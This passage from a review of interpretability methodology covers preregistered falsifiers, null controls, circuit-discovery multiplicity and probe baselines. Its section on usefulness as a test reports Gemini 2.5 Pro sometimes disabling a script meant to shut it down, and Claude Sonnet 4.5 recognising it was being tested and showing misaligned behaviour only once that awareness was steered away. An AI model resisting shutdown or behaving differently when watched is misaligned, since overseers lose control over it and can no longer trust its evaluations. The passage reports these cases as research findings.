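That model did pass on the other intervention, replacement. But the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, which could by itself explain the result. The rules didn't mention edit size, so Eftekharizadeh recorded a pass and reported the imbalance next to it. The threshold for the control's own effect, though set in advance, was also too loose to rule out much. The largest cue effect was 0.0028, so a control's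 effect could be many times stronger and still fall within 0.10 of zero.

### Forty-two predictions

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered 42 predictions about how small language models gain and lose grammatical rules during training. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 couldn't be scored. For each of seven groups of predictions, they also stated in advance what would refute it, and this occurred for two of the seven.

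Li and Sreedhar's main example was the rule that a girl's name calls for "she". A model trained on web text completed phrases like "Sue cried because" correctly 94% of the time early in training. Later its accuracy fell almost to zero, because it had started to predict "he", the more common pronoun. Models trained on simple children's stories, which give the rule much more support, kept following it. They tracked the competition between the two pronouns with a margin, log p(she) − log p(he), which is positive when the model rates "she" as more probable.

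One falsifier concerned this mechanism. The prediction assumed that every model trained on web text would end with accuracy below 50%, but one ended at 77%. In both runs where Li and Sreedhar could test the timing, the margin still changed sign at about the time the behaviour collapsed.

The other falsifier concerned whether the rule could be restored. Li and Sreedhar expected that adding sentences that follow the rule to the web text would bring it back. They added these sentences at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in the children's stories, but no model recovered it. The opposite edit, which turned "she" into "he" after girls' names, destroyed the rule as predicted. The failure to restore the rule became one of the paper's main findings, that rules are easier to destroy than to restore. This finding is more believable because they had predicted that restoring the rule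 would work.

The researchers then wondered whether the added sentences had come too late in training. After seeing the first failure but before any new run, they registered a dated amendment. They put all the added sentences before the point of collapse, but this also failed.

Several of the unscoreable predictions involved a predicted null. Li and Sreedhar predicted that editing the pronouns would not affect four unrelated abilities, and they had agreed beforehand to void any condition where two or more of them suffered. This happened at one strength of the edit, so they discarded a result that would otherwise have counted in their favour. In another experiment, they had written only that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise", so they had to choose a tolerance during scoring, and they chose 0.05. Accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, so the late choice hardly mattered, but with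 a less clear result it could have determined whether the prediction passed.

### Fixed thresholds with a changing measure

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical bars for claiming to understand a two-layer transformer that reads sequences of brackets. The explanation was a specification of the network, with a role for each part. Its outputs had to match the network's to within a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between probability distributions) of 0.0001, and its weights had to match with a squared error below 0.001. Its predictions of the effects of replacing components had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99, and its predictions for ablating components had to separately meet the same threshold.

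McCann set thresholds in advance so that a claim that misses one "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The behavioural score was 0.000174, which is 1.74 times the limit of 0.0001, and he reported it as a near miss. He traced most of the error to places where the network's estimate of a bracket's nesting depth was uncertain.

The network passed the other three thresholds, but McCann says these passes were trivial. He had planned to write the specification by hand but instead used a tidied and labelled copy of the trained network, so the weights were bound to match. He also changed the method for predicting the effects of interventions. The original method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. Its replacement, integrated gradients, is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measured effect, apart from rounding. The thresholds stayed the same, but the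 changes to the measures made failure impossible, so a falsifier has to fix the measure as well as the threshold.

The bars became real tests when McCann applied the specification to four more networks with the same design. The best weight errors were between 0.26 and 0.30, hundreds of times the limit, and the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. The two correlation bars amounted to a single measurement here. Three of the four networks still passed the behavioural bar.

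This led him to a new hypothesis, that separately trained networks do the same computation in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than guessing their average. After he fitted one rotation between the two networks, the SAE explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A similar correction recovered 85% to 99% in nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters. The original thresholds didn't cover the rotation hypothesis, so they help explain how he found it but don't test it.

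### How much freedom there is to remove

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a researcher's choices can alter a conclusion about a circuit. He tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. He varied seven choices, including the algorithm for finding the circuit, the way of knocking out connections, the score, the size cutoff and the wording of the prompts, and took every option from a published implementation. He registered the plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

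One algorithm crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers did the work and how large the circuit was. If n_c of the N circuits lead to statement c, the chance that two different combinations disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

This flip rate was 73.2%, against a registered threshold of 20%. The most common statement, accounting for 41.1% of the circuits, was that a large circuit in the early layers performed the computation, followed by the statement that a small circuit in the late layers did (28.5%).

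Requiring everyone to use the same score reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Differences in circuit size accounted for much of the rest. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, two analysts would still disagree about the layers 27.1% of the time. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2%, so the discovered circuits do contain information. The study covers one model and one task, and a setting that appears in published code may not be as good as the alternatives. Still, someone who wanted to find the answer in the early layers, or in the late ones, could have found defensible settings that put it there.

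Behavioural experiments on AI have the same problem. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a language model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis choices. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

Registering one combination of settings would stop a researcher from searching through the others, but the choice might still be arbitrary. Two people could register different settings in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about GPT-2. Vaccaro suggests registering a range of settings and a rule for combining the results, which is close to what Mahale did.

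### Does it get in the way of discovery?

Much interpretability research consists of looking inside a model to see what is there, and it is hard to set a threshold for something nobody has noticed yet. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. People discovered cells long before anyone counted white blood cells to study cancer.

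Defenders of preregistration mostly accept this. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and Vaccaro asks only that researchers label exploration as exploration and test any surprising result separately. Separate tests are easier to run in interpretability than in many fields, because new prompts are easy to produce and small models are quick to retrain. Eftekharizadeh could revise his methods freely on one part of the data because he held out another part. Li and Sreedhar trained 18 extra models, which took about 8 hours on a single graphics processor, and left them unexamined for a later replication.

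Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little point in preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, presumably because anyone can run it again. She replies that cheap experiments also make it easy to try many versions and publish the one that worked. Releasing the code lets others repeat the final version but doesn't tell them about the rest, so her template asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering. The objection about exploration is a good reason not to require researchers to say what would refute their claim at the start of a project, but a much weaker reason for leaving this out once the paper makes a definite claim.

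### Who can check the date?

Many of these registrations are records that the authors keep themselves. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, recorded its predictions in files with the date and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and notes that these are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since someone published the hash, but not that the file is older than the data. *LawKAN* (2026), on a new type of neural network layer, relies on an internal journal that its authors will show to editors and reviewers on request.

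Many such records are unflattering, which is some indirect evidence that they are honest. *LawKAN* lists 130 predictions, of which 83 met their threshold and 29 were wrong. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people merge models, reports that 7 of its 14 predictions held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. It also keeps every version of the plan, including one revised after a result came in. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the reverse of what it set out to show about the geometry of SAE features in Gemma. Someone inventing predictions after the fact would probably have made them match the results. But a long list may include failures that don't weaken the main claim, and researchers with embarrassing records may not publish them.

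A public registry shows when a prediction was registered, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the experiment first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register their prompts, analysis and rule for choosing a model on the public platform AsPredicted, then run the decisive test on a model released later. They can't have already tested a model that didn't exist, and settings tuned to give a desired answer on one model often fail on the next. This would suit a claim that language models in general have a sentiment direction, but it wouldn't help with a claim about a particular component of GPT-2, which has been public for years.

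### The motive to hide a failed null

Researchers who use a null result to support a claim have a reason to leave out tests that were expected to give a null result but didn't. In *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023) looked for signs of this in the placebo tests of 377 papers published in 11 journals between 2009 and 2021.

Even if every placebo effect is zero, 5% of the tests should be significant at the 5% level by chance. The average share in these papers was 3.10% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 4.0%). The shortfall was clearest for the most damaging result, a significant placebo effect in the same direction as the main finding. Chance alone should produce this result in 2.5% of tests, but the papers reported it in 1.29%. The true gap is probably larger, because some placebo effects are bound to be real and should have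 pushed the share above 5%. Nearly all the papers concluded that the placebo tests supported their method.

Dreber and colleagues can't tell whether authors left out the bad results or journals rejected the papers that contained them. Their figures come from economics, and the rate in interpretability could be higher or lower. But the incentive is similar, and it would be just as easy to leave out a result in which a random vector unexpectedly changed a model's sentiment.

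They suggest registering the placebo tests in advance, or having journals accept papers before the authors collect the data. They admit that neither works well for economists who may already have the data, and the same applies to anyone studying a model whose weights are public. For their own study, they had a research assistant search the journals and withhold the list of papers until they had posted their plan. Registration also helps only if someone compares the plan with the published paper. Dreber and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that economists often depart from their plans without making that clear.

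## The case that passing a null test proves little

A researcher can register in advance what result would refute a claim, compare the finding with a hundred random networks, report every control, and still be wrong about how the model works. Some critics point out that a null test can rule out only the rival explanation it was designed for. Others think interpretability researchers should spend less time on null tests and ask whether their methods can do anything useful that simpler methods can't.

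### Two circuits that both fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to illustrate the first problem. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output therefore always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

Suppose a researcher claims that the circuit {A} does the computation, and so predicts a null result from ablating everything outside it. The researcher fixes B at 0, and the output stays the same for both inputs, as predicted. As a control, the researcher can test an empty circuit, which fixes both components at 0 and gets the output wrong whenever X is 1. {A} fits perfectly and beats the control, but so does {B}. However many inputs the researcher tries, the likelihood ratio between {A} and {B} stays at 1.

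Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse, because it eliminates {A, B}, the full account, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

To tell the candidate circuits apart, the researcher has to intervene on the components one at a time. The table gives the real network's output and the output each circuit implies. Changing a component outside a circuit does not affect the output that circuit implies, because the component is fixed at 0 in that circuit.

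| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. Méloux and colleagues argue that before running the last two tests, researchers should report that either pathway is enough and the data fit both. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that fit perfectly. But in a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Even in small networks, earlier work found many incompatible circuits that were both faithful to the network and as small as possible.

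They distinguish this problem from three others: noisy estimates, explanations that fit poorly, and measurements that don't match the claim (such as reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes something). Ordinary statistics can deal with noise, and null networks can deal with much of the mismatch between measurement and claim, but neither helps when several explanations fit equally well.

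### Measuring what a test lets through

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) starts with an example from physics. Physicists who simplify a complicated system usually want the simplified variables to predict their own future, a property called closure. A description that turns every state of the system into the number 0 does this perfectly, since 0 is always followed by 0. This empty description passed a closure test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and the other five failed only because the calculation ran into undefined values. It failed every time on a second test, which checked whether chosen measurements of the original system could be recovered from the simplified one.

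The paper defines three rates for judging a test like this. Let G be the test researchers use to accept a finding, and let H be a separate test of something that should follow if the finding is true.

- The null acceptance rate is the share of null candidates that pass G.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that pass G.
- The consequence agreement rate is P(H passes | G passes), calculated over candidates that are not nulls.

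A test that rejected everything would accept no nulls, so the positive acceptance rate is also needed. In 24 constructed systems with known answers, closure alone accepted 47 of 72 nulls. Closure and the recovery test together accepted none of the nulls and all 24 correct simplifications. When the software had to find the simplifications itself, 17 of the 24 passed. On the chaotic systems it found none that passed, so the evidence that the combined tests accept good simplifications comes only from the constructed systems.

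### A similarity score that leaves out the mapping

The same paper gives an example from interpretability. Suppose someone claims that a matrix W translates the activations of one model into those of another. A common way to compare two models' activations is a score called linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Let X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same inputs, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. Then

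CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when inputs that are similar to each other in one model are also similar to each other in the other.

The formula for CKA doesn't include W, the translation between the two models' activations. Following W with a random rotation sends the translated activations to the wrong places but leaves CKA exactly the same. CKA can show that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but it can't support a particular translation between them, even with more data.

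In tests on pairs of Pythia models, the median CKA was 0.61 with or without the rotation. But the rotation lowered the R² of the translated activations from 0.82 to −0.96, far worse than always guessing the average. The acceptance rule required either CKA or R² to exceed 0.5, and mappings passed it in 12 of 20 null evaluations. They would have passed in only 2 if the rule had used R² alone.

An intervention distinguished the real mapping from the nulls much better. The experimenters changed an activation in the first model, used W to carry the change over to the second, and checked whether the two models' outputs shifted in the same way. The median correlation between the shifts was 0.80 for the real mapping and close to zero for every null.

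### Sixteen rejected nulls and many unsupported labels

CKA failed because it let nulls through. The paper's experiment on SAEs examines a test that rejected all of them.

The experiment used SAEs trained on two layers each of two Pythia models. Every feature was labelled by enrichment, using the next token whose frequency rose most when the feature was active. If a token makes up 0.1% of the text but 2% of next tokens when the feature is active, the enrichment is 20. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4.

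They tried four nulls in each layer: a random direction, a real feature's vector with its coordinates shuffled, the same vector with noise added, and a feature that almost never activates. All 16 failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2. But 16 is a small sample. Even if the nulls were independent draws from one population, zero passes would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 17%. The nulls were also made in only four ways, and the paper describes the set as limited because adding noise destroyed nearly all of the original feature's enrichment.

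They then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and tested the labels on text they had not used for labelling. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the activations and measured the rise in the model's prediction loss, both where the labelled token came next (ΔL_concept) and everywhere else (ΔL_elsewhere). The score was

S = (ΔL_concept − ΔL_elsewhere) / standard error

A label counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss on the labelled token had risen. Of the 405 features that could be tested and matched with controls, 45% had supported labels. The controls were other features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different label. Only 0.5% of them passed when tested on the original feature's token.

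Enrichment is informative, since enriched features were about 90 times as likely to pass as features with similar activity. But the 16 rejected nulls weren't good grounds for trusting all 405 labels, because the ablation test didn't support most of those labels.

Some of the unsupported labels may still be right, because the ablation test could have missed real effects. A positive control ablated directions chosen to have a strong influence on the labelled token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these, while supporting 40% of the enriched features and none of the controls. In the larger model, the positive control often failed, so a negative result there means little. The opposite intervention, adding each feature where it was normally inactive, supported 65% of the labels, though without matched controls. About 30% of the labels failed both tests.

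Most of the features that couldn't be tested had labels that were too rare in the test text. Of these 191 features, 118 had the label "send", a token from the name Townsend. The token occurred 140 times in the labelling text, always in the same article, and never in the test text. Random directions can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the features really were enriched for the token in the labelling text.

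The researchers committed in advance to withdrawing the claim if the confidence interval for the gap between features and controls included zero. Their first run gave 46% for features and 7% for controls. They then changed several parts of the analysis, including how they defined a feature's concept, and got 45% for features and 0.5% for controls, with an interval for the gap of 29 to 58 percentage points. They made these changes after seeing results, but both runs showed a large gap.

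### Usefulness as the test

Other critics ask how a method compares with the best simple alternative. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now judges most of its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that should indicate progress towards a larger safety goal.

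The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features, and later concluded that it didn't know how to interpret those numbers. Nobody could say what level of error would make an SAE useful. The team learned more by predicting that probes built from a few SAE features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false.

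It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

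Sometimes the simplest method that works involves activations. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. In this case, simple steering worked better than more complicated methods, including SAEs.

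The team says that when a project aims at understanding, the proxy task can be an empirical, falsifiable prediction, which could include a predicted null. But beating a random vector would not justify a new steering method if adding a sentence to the prompt worked better.

### Prompting against steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of this kind, *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels, had a language model write texts with and without each one, and tested a range of methods on two Gemma 2 models.

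One task was to detect the concept in a text. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The other task was to make the model use the concept when answering ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

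| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAE features did better than chance at detection, so they would have passed a comparison with a random classifier, but they did much worse than counting words. Prompting was better at steering than every method that added a vector to the activations, and by a wider margin in the larger model.

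The table also shows that success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Linear probes were among the best detectors and among the worst steering methods. Using labelled texts to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

A poor benchmark score, like a failed prediction, can have several causes. Wu and colleagues warned that the public labels often described individual words and missed broader ideas, which accounted for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by relabelling features. They compared each feature's activity on Stack Exchange posts with users' tags for those posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features scored below prompting but close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute and had scored about 0.6 on the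 larger Gemma model.

This is evidence that AxBench underrated some SAE features because of bad labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each set of posts, so the result is weaker evidence about a typical feature. They also question whether prompting is a fair baseline, since developers train these models to follow prompts. It is fair if the goal is to make a model talk about baseball, but the fact that asking the model also works is little help in judging whether a feature represents baseball.

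### Potts's critique of both camps

Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote AxBench, thinks the field adopted SAEs in 2024 without enough evidence that they worked. In a famous demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic amplified SAE features for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Potts objects that Anthropic didn't compare this with simply prompting the model to talk about the bridge.

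He has some sympathy for Olah and Jermyn's view that a young science needs room for qualitative work, but he worries that a field without benchmarks will follow fashion. A benchmark lets an unknown group show that an odd idea works, whereas without one, well-known laboratories get attention for their ideas whether or not they work. He accepts that benchmarks can also encourage small improvements to old methods, so he proposes making new ones often; AxBench took a few months and a small budget.

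Potts is also critical of the causal methods he helped develop. One searches for a direction in the activations such that swapping its value between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. A wide enough search may find a direction that works by accident, even in a random network. His group has compared its results with random baselines since its first work on the method, but he puts more weight on whether a direction keeps working on new kinds of examples. In his experience, structure found in random networks doesn't generalise meaningfully.

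He points out two limits to that remedy. A researcher who fits the direction on every relevant example has none left to test it on. And Sutter and colleagues have proved that sufficiently powerful non-linear methods can find almost any structure in a network, so a demanding test on new examples may not rule out a false explanation.

### Useful methods with false explanations

The two-pathway network also illustrates a weakness of usefulness as a test. Someone who wrongly believes that A is the only route to the output can still reliably turn the output on by setting A to 1. The mistake shows up only when they try to turn the output off by setting A to 0, because B keeps it on whenever X is 1.

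Méloux and colleagues agree that explanations should be useful, but they argue that a benchmark without a null can still produce dead salmons, because a method may raise a score for reasons unrelated to its explanation. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 example, the rise in misaligned behaviour is useful to know about whatever caused it. But concluding that the vector worked by making the model less aware of the test also requires ruling out generic disruption.

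*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate goals that should be scored separately. When researchers track both, they tend to favor the metric because it is easier to read. Methods that look inside a model take more work to develop. If they also have to beat easier methods that don't, the research that survives may be the work that raised the score rather than the work that explained the model.

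The post's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that the text may describe structure that isn't in the activation, and that there is no way to tell which part of the activation produced the text. A safety team could find such descriptions helpful on average and still be misled by one that describes the model as thinking about being tested.

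Leo Gao defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing in part that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* doesn't entirely side with either camp, but agrees with the pragmatists that research must be grounded in actual behaviour and data.

The disagreement matters most when people rely on a method outside the conditions in which they tested it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways success on the proxy task could fail to reflect success at the real goal, including by testing on different data. A predicted null would be one way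 to do this. If the detector responds to deception, its score should not rise when an honest model writes about lies.

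## What a fair null is for a probe

A lie detector of this kind is a probe, and a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the claim behind it. A high score may mean that the network has put the information into a form that is easy to read. But it could also mean that the probe learned the task from its training examples, using the activations only to identify the current word, or that the text contains some other cue that usually accompanies the property. A fair null removes whatever the claim is about and keeps everything else that could produce a high score, including the probe's ability to memorise.

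Researchers worked out most of the options for a fair null between 2018 and 2021, mainly by probing two early language models, ELMo and BERT, for grammar. Later work has mostly adapted them to new models and questions.

### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the same sentences, activations and probe but replaced the labels. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. If the tag drawn for "cat" was past-tense verb, that was the correct label for "cat" in every sentence.

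Grammar is no help with these labels. The probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, so its accuracy on the control task shows how far memorisation alone can take it. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several probes on the first layer of ELMo above the word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
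|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise so many arbitrary labels could have memorised many of the real ones too. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't help. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the selectivity of the 1,000-unit probe fell slightly, to 4.1.

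Selectivity depends partly on how easily the probe learns the control task, so it doesn't measure the share of the accuracy that comes from the network. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. In the control version, each vocabulary word was randomly assigned to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, for a selectivity of −0.7. ELMo can't contain a negative amount of syntax, so the random rule must have been easier for that probe to learn. A simpler probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%, for a higher selectivity of 6.6, but Hewitt and Liang accept that the larger probe may have found real information that the simpler one couldn't extract.

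### Shuffled labels

What a null can test depends on how the researcher randomises the labels. If they shuffle the labels across individual occurrences of words, "cat" may be labelled a noun in one sentence and a preposition in the next. Nothing the probe memorises will then help with new sentences, so its accuracy should fall to about that of always guessing the most common label. This null can expose a faulty procedure, such as trying many probes and reporting the one that did best on the test data. But it can't show how much a probe gained by memorising words, because the shuffle also destroys the link between words and labels.

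A more careful shuffle of the labels preserves the cue the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success while removing any other relationship between the activation and success.

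The score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance). The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes. Position therefore can't explain the result, but another property that varies among activations at the same position could.

### Untrained encoders

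Zhang and Bowman kept the real labels but used an untrained LSTM as the baseline. Probes on it predicted parts of speech nearly as well as probes on trained LSTMs, but only when the probes had plenty of training examples.

The untrained network also provided a null for claims about where a model stores information. Earlier work on translation models had found that probes for parts of speech did better on the first layer than on the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in untrained networks. In one LSTM, the probe scored 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second. They suggest that the pattern comes at least partly from the architecture rather than from what each layer learned.

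An untrained network and a control task can lead to different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang tried both on ELMo, using an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word embeddings as input.

| Activations | Linear probe, real tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained network and less accurate than one on the first layer. But the second layer has the highest selectivity, because its activations make it harder to tell which word is which. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on this layer has to rely on something closer to the part of speech itself. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the control task measures how easily a probe can memorise words, not what it uses on the real task.

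An untrained encoder, like the randomised BERT and Pythia in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is the right comparison for a claim about what training added. To test a claim about how much the probe contributed, the researcher needs to keep the trained network and change the labels.

### Is a better probe just a better estimate?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to restraining the probe at all. They define probing as measuring how much information an activation R carries about a label T:

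I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label without seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the number still needed after seeing it. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly. But any probe q has an average prediction loss, H_q(T | R), that is at least as large, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A more accurate probe lowers the loss and brings the estimate closer to the truth. On this view, choosing a weak probe for its selectivity makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the choice between saying that the network encodes the structure and saying that the probe learned the task. They call it a false dichotomy because a probe can't learn the task from activations that don't contain the information.

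More specifically, they objected that control tasks are unlike real language because every word has a single tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a tagger must use the rest of the sentence to decide which. They also objected that choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

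They still proposed a baseline, one that removes the context. They replaced each BERT activation with a fixed vector for the word from fastText, an older system, and trained the best probe they could on each. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe reduced this to 0.23 bits, and the fastText probe reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. For labels of grammatical relations, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, by at most about 12%.

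In Basque, BERT's measured advantage was −0.06 bits. In theory, the advantage can't be negative, because a BERT activation identifies the word and so contains all the information in the fixed vector. Even the best probe tested on BERT must therefore have missed some of the information in the activations.

A bigger problem is that this definition leaves nothing to discover about the network. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, by the data-processing argument that Garg later used. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English and not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that researchers should find a rigorous way to measure how easy the information is to extract.

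### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed such a measure a month earlier in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The description length is the number of bits she needs.

In one version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first without any model, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one predicted with 90% confidence costs about 0.15 bits. They retrain the probe after each block. If the first block contains t₁ labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the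 first i blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total code length is small. If the probe has to memorise each word separately, its poor early predictions make the total large, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using a large probe with two hidden layers. At ELMo's embedding layer, the probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but sending the random tags took 302 kilobits and sending the real ones took 173. At the next layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly, gave similar results and also pruned units the probe didn't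 need. At the embedding layer, the probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 214 and 137.

They repeated the comparison at the embedding layer with ten probes that varied in size and design. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten, while description length was always shorter for the real ones. This consistency is a strong point in favour of description length, because a researcher who has to tune the probe until the control comes out right also gains some freedom to choose the result.

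The gap between trained and untrained networks was also wider in description length than in accuracy. On a different set of part-of-speech data, probes scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the embeddings. Encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the random one, about 50% more. Voita and Titov note that Zhang and Bowman had measured a similar kind of effort by limiting the training data, and Hewitt and Liang by shrinking the probe.

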